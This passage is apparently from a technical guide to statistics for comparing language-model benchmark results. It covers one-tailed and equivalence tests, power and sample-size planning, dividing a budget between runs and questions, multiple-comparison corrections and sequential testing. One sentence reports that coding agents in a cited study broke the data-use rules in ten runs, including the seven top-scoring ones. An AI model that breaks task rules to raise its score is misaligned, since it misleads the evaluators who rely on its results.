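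A prediction alone doesn't justify a one-tailed test, even if the analyst wrote it down, because most developers expect their new model to win. UCLA's page advises considering what would happen if an effect in the other direction went unnoticed, and using one tail only if the consequences would be negligible. Analytics-Toolkit's *One-tailed vs Two-tailed Tests of Significance in A/B Testing* also bases the choice on the decision instead of the prediction, but it recommends one tail whenever the two directions would lead to different actions, which covers nearly every comparison of language models. The company behind it sells a one-tailed calculator. Its rule is defensible if the analyst plans a test in each direction and reports the error rate of each, but it doesn't justify testing only the direction that suits the developer.

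### Confidence bounds for a directional claim

A one-tailed test corresponds to a confidence interval that has a limit on only one side. For A's lead *d*, the lower 95% bound is

*d* − 1.645 × SE = 3.5 − 3.3 = 0.2 points

and the upper 95% bound is 3.5 + 3.3 = 6.8 points. Each bound has a 5% chance of falling on the wrong side of the true gap, so together they form a 90% interval. A paper that reports a one-tailed p-value of 0.040 beside the usual 95% interval, −0.4 to 7.4, will confuse readers, because the interval includes zero. It should report the lower bound or the 90% interval as well. With few runs, the t distribution's larger value replaces 1.645.

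The same two bounds can test several kinds of claim:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Condition at the 5% level | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | δ ≤ 0 | lower bound above 0 | met |
| A is worse than B | δ ≥ 0 | upper bound below 0 | not met |
| A is less than 2 points worse than B | δ ≤ −2 | lower bound above −2 | met |
| A and B are within 5 points of each other | δ ≤ −5 or δ ≥ 5 | both bounds between −5 and 5 | not met |

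The analyst should choose the claim before seeing the data. In the following cases, the decision to be made usually determines which claim to test.

### Detecting a regression

A company that updates the software behind a model may want an alarm if scores fall. An improvement needs no response, so the company can justify a one-tailed test for a decline. With a standard error of 2.0 points, this test at the 5% level raises the alarm when the new version scores more than 3.3 points below the old one.

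If such a test finds no drop, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If the update really lowered the score by 3 points, the test would miss the drop 56% of the time. A significance level of 10% reduces this to 41%, and it is easy to defend when a false alarm only leads to another set of runs. But if the company has to show that the new version is good enough, it should use a test whose null hypothesis is that the new version is not good enough.

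### Showing that a score lies below a safety threshold

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that can complete 20% or more of a set of dangerous tasks. The null hypothesis should be that the model's true success rate is at least 20%, and the developer should have to reject it before releasing the model. A small or noisy evaluation will usually fail to reject it. If the null hypothesis were that the success rate is below 20%, the developer could pass most easily by testing as little as possible.

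If the model completes 31 of 200 tasks in one run, or 15.5%, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.56 points and an upper 95% bound of 19.7%. This is below the 20% threshold, so the model appears to pass. However, a model with a true rate of 20% would complete 31 tasks or fewer about 6% of the time, which is more than the 5% the test allows. The ordinary formula's bound is too low because it calculates the standard error at 15.5%, where scores vary less than at 20%. The Wilson method gives an upper bound of 20.2%, so the model fails.

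An inaccurate confidence limit affects one-tailed tests more than two-tailed ones. In a two-tailed interval, a limit that is too cautious on one side may offset one that is too low on the other, so the overall coverage can look acceptable. A safety claim depends on a single limit, so no second limit can offset its error. The analyst should use an exact or Wilson bound for a single run, and a method that treats each task as one unit for repeated runs. The 5% level is only a convention, and a developer who thinks it would be very harmful to wrongly declare a model safe should choose a stricter level.

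### Non-inferiority

A cheaper model doesn't have to beat an expensive one to be worth using, as long as it is not much worse. In a non-inferiority test, the analyst chooses a margin *m*, the largest loss in accuracy that the saving would justify, and tests whether the true loss is smaller:

z = (*d* + *m*) / SE

where *d* is the cheaper model's score minus the other's. If A is the cheaper model and the margin is 2 points, then z = (3.5 + 2)/2.0 = 2.75, and the one-tailed p-value is 0.003. A is clearly not worse than B by 2 points or more. If B is the cheaper model, *d* is −3.5, and even with a margin of 5 points z is only 0.75 and the p-value 0.23. The data can't rule out that B is more than 5 points worse.

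UCLA's page gives a test of whether a cheaper drug is less effective as an example of a proper one-tailed test, but it doesn't mention a margin. A non-significant result in that test would not show that the drug is just as good. The researcher needs a margin to show non-inferiority, and has to fix it in advance because almost any model is non-inferior if the margin is wide enough.

Showing non-inferiority with a small margin takes a lot of data. If A and B were equally good, a test with the example's 200 questions and five runs would show non-inferiority 80% of the time with a margin of 5 points, but only 26% of the time with a margin of 2 points.

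### Equivalence

To show that a change makes no important difference in either direction, researchers usually run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true gap is above −*m* and the other whether it is below *m*, and they claim equivalence only if both are significant. Each test can use the full 5% level because both must succeed. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −*m* and *m*.

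For A and B, that interval runs from 0.2 to 6.8 points, so the data can't show equivalence within 5 points. With a standard error of 2.0, the interval would be ±3.3 points even if two models had identical scores, so this design can't show that two models are within 3 points of each other.

Gull and colleagues used the method to test whether models do better on their engineering benchmark because they recognize the wording of the problems. A language model rephrased problems without changing the numbers, and experts kept 275 rephrased problems from 114 templates. None of the eleven models tested showed a significant change in accuracy after correction for multiple tests. The 90% interval for the change lay within the chosen margin of ±5 points for nine models, but the results don't rule out a larger change for the other two.

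The other two models, Qwen3-235B-2507 and gpt-oss-20b, also had the least precise results. The smallest changes the test could detect with 80% power were 5.2 and 7.9 points, respectively, so the lack of a significant change is only weak evidence that rephrasing had no effect. Rephrasing moved both models' scores by more than repeated runs on the original problems did, so it may have had a real effect.

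The five highest-scoring models in the study are within 1.9 points of one another. A 4-point change would fall within the equivalence margin but could move a model from first place to last among the five. The intervals show that familiar wording does not explain a large part of these models' scores, but it could still affect their ranking.

Gull and colleagues also used the same margin to identify important improvements. When they turned on reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, the whole 90% interval for the gain in accuracy was above 5 points. This is stronger evidence than a significant difference from zero, which can occur even when the gain is small.

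### A new architecture and 27 comparisons

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, use a one-tailed test to show that their design beats a standard one. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Normally a separate component, the router, selects which ones. In the new design, each expert itself determines whether it is used. The researchers trained both designs at three sizes, with up to about 0.8 billion parameters, and tested each model on nine benchmarks.

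This gave 27 pairs of scores. The new design scored higher in 16 of them, and its average over all 27 was 0.77 points higher. A one-tailed paired t-test gave t = 1.858 and p = 0.037, and the paper concludes that the improvement is statistically significant. The improvement was not significant at any of the three sizes alone, with one-tailed p-values of 0.089, 0.233 and 0.135.

A two-tailed test on all 27 pairs gives a p-value of 0.074, which is not significant by the usual two-tailed standard. The paper states a directional hypothesis but does not say when the researchers chose it or how they would have treated a clear result in the opposite direction.

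Treating the 27 pairs as independent is also pseudo-replication, because each benchmark appears three times. SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accounts for about 17 of the 21 points of net gain, with gains of 4.5, 8.0 and 4.6 points. Across the other 24 pairs, the new design scored higher in 13 and lower in 11, with an average gain of about 0.16 points.

The benchmark is the better unit of analysis for a claim about language tasks in general. Averaging each benchmark's gains over the three sizes leaves nine values, and a t-test on those gives a one-tailed p-value of roughly 0.14. Accounting for the shared benchmarks therefore weakens the result more than using a two-tailed test does.

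The gain on SST-2 is hard to interpret. The standard design scored between 49.1% and 49.3%, about what guessing would score on a test with two possible answers. At the smallest size, it and two other designs all scored 49.08%, which suggests that all three gave the same answer to nearly every review. The new design scored 54% to 57%, but a small shift in a model's preference for one answer can change such a score a lot. Another experiment in the paper supports this suspicion. When Liu, Han and colleagues changed the threshold at which experts take part, the SST-2 score rose sharply at some settings, which they describe as an anomaly and not a systematic benefit.

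The paper's perplexity results are better evidence for the design. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The new design reduced it by 12% to 19% at every size with about the same amount of computation. But the main comparison trained each design only once per size, so even these results don't show how much the gap would change with a different training seed.

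## Choosing the number of questions and runs

If A really is 3.5 points better than B, a two-tailed test with 200 questions and five runs has only a 42% chance of detecting the lead. A measured lead has to exceed 3.9 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour would overstate the true gap at least slightly. An analyst can calculate both the chance of detection and the significance threshold before running the benchmark.

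### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a design will find with a stated probability, usually 80%:

minimum detectable effect = (critical value + 0.84) × SE

At the 5% level, the critical value is 1.96 two-tailed and 1.645 one-tailed. If the true gap only equalled the significance threshold, the measured gap would fall short of it half the time. The true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold for the measured gap to pass 80% of the time. (For 90% power, the number is 1.28.)

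With a standard error of 2.0 points, the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points two-tailed and 5.0 one-tailed. Other designs give these two-tailed values, in points:

| Runs per model | 200 questions | 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 2.0 |

So no number of runs on these 200 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 3.5-point lead in generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, about seven runs of each model would be enough.

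Miller turns the formula round to give the number of questions:

n = (critical value + 0.84)² × (w + sA/RA + sB/RB) / gap²

Here RA and RB are the numbers of runs of models A and B. Detecting a 3.5-point lead takes about 1,540 questions with one run of each model, or 510 with five. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a 3-point gap, no sampling variance and w = 1/9, which requires 969. The 1/9 repeats the error in Miller's calculation of the benefit of pairing. The stated correlation of 0.5 implies w = 1/12, which requires only 727 questions. But most comparisons do include sampling variance. With the variance components for A and B, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,100 questions with one run of each model, or 700 with five, so 1,000 is a sensible target for developers who expect evaluators to repeat their runs.

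Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* calculates the minimum detectable effect for well-known benchmarks, assuming one run, accuracy near 50% and an unpaired test. Under Wang's rule of thumb for the variance of a gap, pairing by question divides these figures by about 1.4:

| Benchmark | Questions | Unpaired | Paired, by Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 15.2 points | 10.9 points |
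| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 13.9 points | 10.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 8.8 points | 6.3 points |
| MATH (full set) | 5,000 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |

Sabr Research also says that a single run cannot distinguish a reported gap below the minimum detectable effect from zero. This confuses the true gap with the measured one. On SWE-bench Verified, a measured gap of 7 points is below the minimum detectable effect but would be significant even in the unpaired test, where the threshold is about 6.2 points. The minimum detectable effect is for planning an evaluation, and the analyst should use the confidence interval once the results are in.

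### What more runs and more questions buy

More runs shrink the sampling variance and the run-level variance. More questions shrink the question variance and the sampling variance. If nothing shifts whole runs, going from 200 to 800 questions halves the standard error, from 2.0 points to 1.0. If each model's runs shift by a standard deviation of 2 points, the same increase lowers it only from 2.4 to 1.6. Going from five runs to 20 on the original 200 questions would lower it to 1.7, for the same number of answers. (It would also measure the run-level variance better, which lowers the critical value.)

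Suppose the analyst can afford 1,000 answers from each model and has plenty of questions to choose from:

| Design | Standard error, no run-level variance | Standard error, run-level standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1 run | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 500 questions, 2 runs | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 200 questions, 5 runs | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 questions, 10 runs | 2.4 points | 2.6 points |

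*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends more questions with fewer attempts at each. This is right for the middle column but is the worst choice in the right-hand column, because a single run carries the full effect of one shift. For a fixed number of answers N per model, the best number of runs is √(N × (tA + tB)/w), which is 4.5 here. If the shifts come from the server, the analyst can get much of the benefit of several runs by spreading one pass through the questions over several evenings.

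### A rule for splitting a budget

New questions are often expensive because somebody has to write and check them. Let c be the cost of adding a question, divided by the cost of one answer from each model. Each question then costs c + R units, and a fixed budget buys fewer questions as R rises. With s for the two sampling variances together and no run-level variance, the variance of the gap is proportional to

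(w + s/R) × (c + R) = wc + s + wR + sc/R

The first two terms do not depend on R. The third rises with R and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

R = √(c × s/w)

For A and B, s/w is 5. If questions are free, one run per question is best. If a question costs as much as one answer from each model, the rule gives about two runs, and if it costs five times as much, the rule gives five. Small departures from these numbers matter little. When the rule gives five runs, using three would make the standard error 3% larger for the same money, and using ten would make it 6% larger.

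Most evaluators use an existing benchmark and can't add questions, so they should use all of its questions and add runs until the sampling variance is small compared with w. For A and B, the standard error is 41% higher with 5 runs than it would be with unlimited runs, and 12% higher with 20.

Some questions can get more runs than others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, one agent passed the formal checks in all five runs on 15 of 32 test cases and failed them in all five on one. Results on the other 16 were mixed, so extra runs on those would have reduced the sampling variance most. The final scores would then have to come from fresh answers on every case. Otherwise a case that the agent passed five times by luck would keep its perfect score, while a case with an unlucky failure would get more runs.

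### A measured ceiling on repetition

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs improve a single model's score. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, and submitted all 15,840 programs to the site's own judge. They define the ceiling as the variance of a score from one run divided by the variance that would remain with unlimited runs:

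ceiling = 1 + sampling variance / question variance

The median was 1.34, and the models ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any of them. The gain is limited because, on about 80% of the problems, a typical model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five.

These figures are for a single model's score, and the ceiling can be much higher for a gap between two models. In the example, A's score has a question variance of 0.14 and a sampling variance of 0.10, so its ceiling is 1.71, the top of the measured range. When A is compared with B, most of the question variance cancels. A's lead has a question variance of only 0.04 and a sampling variance of 0.20, so its ceiling is 1 + 0.20/0.04 = 6, and unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 59%. An evaluator comparing two models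 could therefore run each question far too few times by following the advice of Zhou and colleagues to spend the budget on problems.

The same difference affects their cost rule, which has the same form as the one above but uses the variance components of a single model's score. Under their rule, five runs are the best choice only if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one answer. For the lead of A over B, five runs are the best choice if a new problem costs ten times as much as one answer.

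They also compared models directly and could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Their bootstrap resamples runs as well as problems, so it double-counts some sampling variance. They show that this barely widens the interval for a single score. It has a larger effect on the interval for the difference between two scores, so a few more pairs might be separable without the double-counting.

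### Estimating the components from a pilot

An analyst who plans one run per model can take the total variance from Wang's rule and needs no pilot. To choose between more questions and more runs, the analyst needs separate estimates of w and s, which require a pilot with at least two answers per question from each model. These estimates are calculated as they were for A and B. If the questions come in groups, Miller advises drawing whole groups for the pilot.

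*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot of 100 questions with ten answers each. It adds repeats until the sampling variance divided by the number of repeats is far below the variance between questions, which is Miller's condition for one model's score. Applied to model A alone, this method would suggest that the sampling variance is smaller than the question variance even with one run. For A's lead over B, the two variances become equal only at five runs, so a pilot for a comparison has to include both models.

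Small pilots give rough estimates. With 50 questions and three runs, the estimate of w for A and B would have a standard error of roughly 0.02, half its value. Using real data, Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half of the problems and checked it on the other half. The typical error was about 0.2 to 0.3, which is large compared with the 0.34 by which the median ceiling exceeds 1. Errors in w have a smaller effect on the budget rule, because it depends on the square root of s/w. If the true w were half the estimate, the best number of runs would rise only from 5 to 7.

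Earlier results can replace part of a pilot. Qiu used ten public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much less precise a score becomes when the same number of tasks come from fewer code repositories. The predictions were within 3% of the median loss of precision for 119 other submissions, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Predictions from three submissions were nearly as accurate. The standard design-effect formula was off by 25% to 35% because it doesn't account for the benchmark's limited number of repositories and tasks.

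The number of questions and runs should be chosen to detect the smallest gap that would change the decision, for example the smallest improvement that would justify switching models. The lead measured in a pilot is too noisy to use as this gap. Continuing past the pilot only if the preferred model is ahead is a form of early stopping, because otherwise the test ends at the pilot.

### How many runs coding agents need

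Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs from the standard deviation σ of an agent's run scores:

R = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / gap]²

For their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gap takes 36. At the lowest σ they observed, 0.7 points, a 1-point gap takes 8. These run counts are for benchmark accuracy on the same 500 tasks. For generalized accuracy, with w = 0.04, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.5 points even with unlimited runs on 500 tasks.

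The formula also treats σ as known. According to the paper's table, two runs of each agent are enough to detect a 5-point gap when σ is 1.5. If the analyst has to estimate σ from those four runs, a t-test would detect the gap less than half the time.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) uses 30 runs per configuration and partly justifies this with a calculation that nine are enough to show that scores vary too much to detect a 5-point gap reliably. Detecting the gap itself takes about 11 runs, given the standard deviation of 4 points that the paper assumes. With the same standard deviation, 30 runs can detect a gap of about 3 points.

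Wiedmann and colleagues instead choose enough runs for a reliability of 0.8, where reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between configurations. If one run has reliability ρ, this takes 4(1 − ρ)/ρ runs. But ρ depends on which configurations are in the study. Adding one that performs terribly would raise ρ and lower the recommended number of runs, without making the two best any easier to tell apart.

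**One task, 52 runs each**

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show how many runs it can take to detect a small gap. They paired three coding agents with each of two language models and gave them a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late. An agent could edit the program and test up to 40 versions. The researchers then scored the final program on a million flights the agent had never seen, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

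Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Among the rest, the median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, which was larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings.

In a planned follow-up, the same agents ran 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of the two models. Its average was 0.0091 higher than the smaller version's, a gap of 7.1 standard errors. Yet when the researchers compared one run of each, the smaller model came out ahead 28% of the time. They estimated the runs needed for 80% power as 16 × SD²/gap², a rounded version of the formula above:

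| Comparison | Observed gap (AUC) | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best against worst agent, larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best against worst agent, smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

At the list prices in the paper, the 39 runs of each agent would cost about $750 in total, and the 113 runs about $120 because the smaller model is much cheaper. More runs are probably needed, because the researchers picked the widest gaps between agents after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate their size. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

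The study covers one task, so it can't show which agent is better at machine learning in general. When the researchers retrained the same programs and applied them to flights from the following year, the larger model's lead fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027. More runs on the original flights would have measured the 0.0091 more precisely but would not have revealed this drop.

Someone who wants a good program needs far fewer runs than someone comparing models. Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model did.

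### Prompts and judges

If a claim should hold for other wordings of the prompt, the experimenter also has to choose how many wordings to test. Messing compared ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU. The recommended plan used all 200 available questions before adding new wordings instead of repeats of the old one, and it roughly halved the error. A new wording also produces a new answer, so it reduces the sampling variance as much as a repeat would. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes the same point with simulated ratings of learners' English. Five runs with one prompt and one rating model raised the reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

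When a language model grades the answers, adding questions can't remove the disagreement between judges about which system is better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this with nine judges and 42 systems on questions from three public benchmarks of open-ended answers. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 5. With unlimited questions, it would still be at least 0.40 points, which is larger than the median improvement of 0.28 points in 60 published comparisons.

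Anand's formula uses 1.96 without adding 0.84, so a test would detect a true difference of that size only half the time. For 80% power, the range is 0.8 to 1.0 points. But one of the nine judges was chosen for being weak, and the limit applies only to claims about judges in general. An evaluator who claims only that one named judge prefers A can reduce the uncertainty by adding questions.

Anand also found that the service relaying the requests had cached earlier responses, so at first 99.8% of the repeated calls returned an exact copy and the variance between repeats appeared to be zero. This fault could ruin any pilot, so evaluators should check that their runs produce new answers before concluding that one run is enough.

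### Lowering the temperature changes what is measured

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated runs. In an example with true-or-false questions, the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. The question variance is 1/12 and the sampling variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%. The sampling variance falls to zero, but the question variance rises to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, and more runs can no longer reduce any of it.

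The average score can change too. If the chances are spread from 33% to 100% instead, the expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured larger changes in coding agents. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for coding-agent tasks, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2's two scores were almost equal. With one set of agent software, the change in temperature reversed a ranking. DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, by 34.4% to 23.9% at the recommended temperatures, but lost by 19.2% to 22.3% at zero. The evaluators would not have needed fewer runs at zero, because the standard deviation between runs did not fall for any of the six combinations of model and software, and it rose for four.

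A test at temperature zero therefore compares the models only at that setting, which is appropriate for someone who will use them that way. Everyone else should keep the temperature they intend to use and do repeated runs. Repeated runs are unnecessary for questions that the model answers with a single token and no written reasoning. For these, Miller suggests using the probability that the model gives to the correct answer as its score. This probability is the model's expected score on the question at the intended temperature, so using it removes the sampling variance and makes one pass as precise as unlimited runs.

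## Multiple comparisons, selected runs and reporting

A test at the 5% level keeps its 5% false positive rate only if the analyst would have reported the comparison whatever the result. Suppose a developer tests 20 pairs of equally good models and publishes the one significant gap. The claim is false even if the test used the right unit, the right standard error and two tails, because the developer picked that pair for its extreme result. Picking the best run, picking the best moment to stop, or choosing a tail after seeing the scores also raises the false positive rate.

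### Many models make many pairs

Four models form six pairs, six models form 15, and the 22 models that NIST tested form 231. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, repeated this 2,000 times, and recorded the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests:

| Method, at the 5% level | Family-wise error rate |
|---|---|
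| Six pairwise tests, uncorrected | 19.2% |
| Six pairwise tests with Bonferroni correction | 4.2% |
| One omnibus test of whether any models differ | 5.2% |

Six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The simulated rate is lower because the pairs share models, so a model that scores high by chance leads several others at once. Without correction, the rate would be about 37% with six equally good models and about 94% with 22.

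The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the six p-values has to be at or below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, to be significant. However the tests are related, the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%.

Mandujano Reyes recommends an omnibus test first, then corrected pairwise tests if it is significant. The omnibus test alone controls the error rate only if all the models are equal, so the pairwise tests still need the correction, which some analysts skip because they think the omnibus test is enough. If a fifth, much weaker model joins the four in the simulation, the omnibus test will be significant nearly every time, and uncorrected tests among the other four will produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time, as before. Corrected pairwise tests are valid without an omnibus test.

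### Holm's method

Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's. For *m* tests at the 5% level, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise declare that difference significant and compare the next p-value with 0.05/(*m* − 1), the one after with 0.05/(*m* − 2), and so on.
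4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That difference and all the remaining ones are not significant, even if a later p-value would have met its own threshold.

The relaxed thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose ten of 15 pairs of models are truly equal. Until the method wrongly declares one of those ten pairs different, all ten are among the remaining tests, so the threshold is at most 0.05/10. The chance that any of the ten produces a p-value that small is at most 5%.

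The six models on MMLU-Pro show the method at work. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests, and three of the five survived either correction. In the mixed model, only two of those three met Bonferroni's threshold. Mistral-7B-v0.1's lead over Yi-6B missed it, with a p-value of 0.0034 against 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign of how much a borderline ranking depends on the choice between two defensible procedures. But Holm's method would have kept the third pair (the other p-values here come from the published scores and the 1.30-point standard error):

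| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.05/15 = 0.0033 | significant |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.05/14 = 0.0036 | significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 0.0034 | 0.05/13 = 0.0038 | significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.006 | 0.05/12 = 0.0042 | stop |
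| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.011 | none | not significant |

Tukey's method, designed for comparing all pairs, gives the same three. Its threshold for six models is 2.85 standard errors, below Bonferroni's 2.94. Its guarantee is exact only for balanced data with independent errors, so Mandujano Reyes treats it as an approximation in a mixed model and recommends Holm's or Bonferroni's method where the guarantee matters.

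Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. If A and B were two of six models and the analyst tested all 15 pairs at the Bonferroni threshold, the minimum detectable effect for each pair would rise from 5.6 points to 7.6. An analyst who cares about only one comparison should therefore specify it in advance and test only that one.

### Which tests belong together

Deciding how many tests to correct for takes judgment, and it helps to consider which results the analyst would have announced. A reader who scans a table of six models for the largest gap needs a correction, but a customer who had already planned to choose between two of them does not.

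Testing on several benchmarks creates the same problem as testing several models. If A and B are equally good on ten benchmarks, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 40%, and the chance of at least one in A's favour is about 22%. A developer who tests all ten and reports a win on one should correct for ten tests. A claim that A beats B on every one of the ten needs no correction, because all ten tests have to be significant.

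A few false positives do little harm when a team is screening hundreds of training checkpoints to decide which to examine further. The team can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. When some of the differences are real, this method doesn't limit the chance of at least one false positive to 5%, so it is too weak for a headline claim that one particular model is better than another.

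### The best of several runs

A's five runs scored between 57.0% and 62.5%. If A's developer published only the 62.5%, that score would overstate A's expected score, even though the run itself was correct. The best of five independent runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.6 points when the standard deviation between runs is 2.2 points. The average overstatement grows with the number of runs, to 3.4 points for the best of ten and 5.0 for the best of 50.

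If B's developer does the same with the same number of runs, the two biases roughly cancel. The best runs of A and B score 62.5% and 59.0%, which happens to give the correct gap of 3.5 points. The comparison stays biased when one side has more runs to choose from. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a paper compares the best of five runs of A with a single run of B, using the test for single runs. A will score significantly higher about 8% of the time instead of 2.5%.

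Picking the top model on a leaderboard is the same kind of selection, even if every developer submits only one run. If ten models were equally good on the 200 questions, the top one would score about 3.4 points above the average by luck alone, and it would probably score lower if it were run again.

Developers also pick the best attempt at each question, which has a much larger effect. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a proposed reporting standard for software engineering research, gives an invented example of a model that solves 33% of programming problems on average but scores 93% when the best of ten attempts counts. The higher score is a legitimate measure if users can check ten programs and keep one that works, but it does not estimate expected accuracy, and comparing it with another model's average is meaningless.

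Trying several prompts and reporting the best one inflates a score too. Choosing the prompt on some questions and reporting the score on others avoids this. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best performance out of a model. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result.

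On a benchmark this small, that split would leave only 50 of the 200 questions for the test, doubling the standard error of A's lead to 4.0 points. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of questions usually matters more. For A and B, using 40 questions for tuning and 160 for the test would be better, giving a standard error of 2.2 points. Evaluators who don't need to tune anything can use all 200 for the test.

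### Looking at the results along the way

An analyst who pays for each answer will want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Suppose A and B are equally good, the questions arrive in five batches of 40, and the analyst runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each batch, stopping at the first significant result. The false positive rate is then about 14%. With ten looks it is 19%, with 20 it is 25%, and with an unlimited supply of questions the analyst is certain to find a difference eventually. (Looking after each run instead of each batch of questions inflates the rate somewhat less, because every run reuses the same questions.)

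Each of the five tests is valid on its own, but the overall procedure is flawed because the analyst stops when the gap is unusually large, before later data could shrink it.

A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the results. In a group sequential design, long used in clinical trials, the analyst fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each one. For five equally spaced looks, Pocock's version requires a lead of 2.41 standard errors at every look, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016. The O'Brien–Fleming version requires 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last. Stopping early therefore takes very strong evidence, but the final test is almost as powerful as an ordinary one. A's lead of 1.75 standard errors would fall short of every threshold in both versions.

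A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each answer, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. The analyst can check the results any number of times and stop at any point for any reason. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval applies at one sample size chosen beforehand and may fail if the data determine when to stop. However, at a given sample size, the interval from a confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary one.

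Such a test can take the form of a betting game. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and, on each question that only one model gets right, bets 20% of the current amount on A. The money grows by 20% if A was right and shrinks by 20% if B was. If A and B are equally good, the game is fair, and in a fair game the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every question and declare A better as soon as the amount reaches $20. In the first run of each model, A alone was right on 28 questions and B alone on 21, so the dollar would have become 1.2²⁸ × 0.8²¹ = $1.52, far below the $20 needed.

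*Efficient Sequential Evaluation* combines this idea with earlier models' answers to the same benchmark, using them to help choose the most informative next question. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies anytime-valid methods to leaderboards, where results are analyzed again and again with no fixed end because new models keep arriving.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues for a Bayesian approach to stopping an evaluation, in which the reason for stopping doesn't matter because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. This is correct, but repeated looks still raise the false positive rate. Suppose an analyst with a flat prior checks the results up to five times and stops as soon as either model has more than a 97.5% probability of being better. If the models are equal, the analyst will name a winner 14% of the time, the same rate as with an ordinary test checked as often.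 The method also assumes that questions come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the evaluation.

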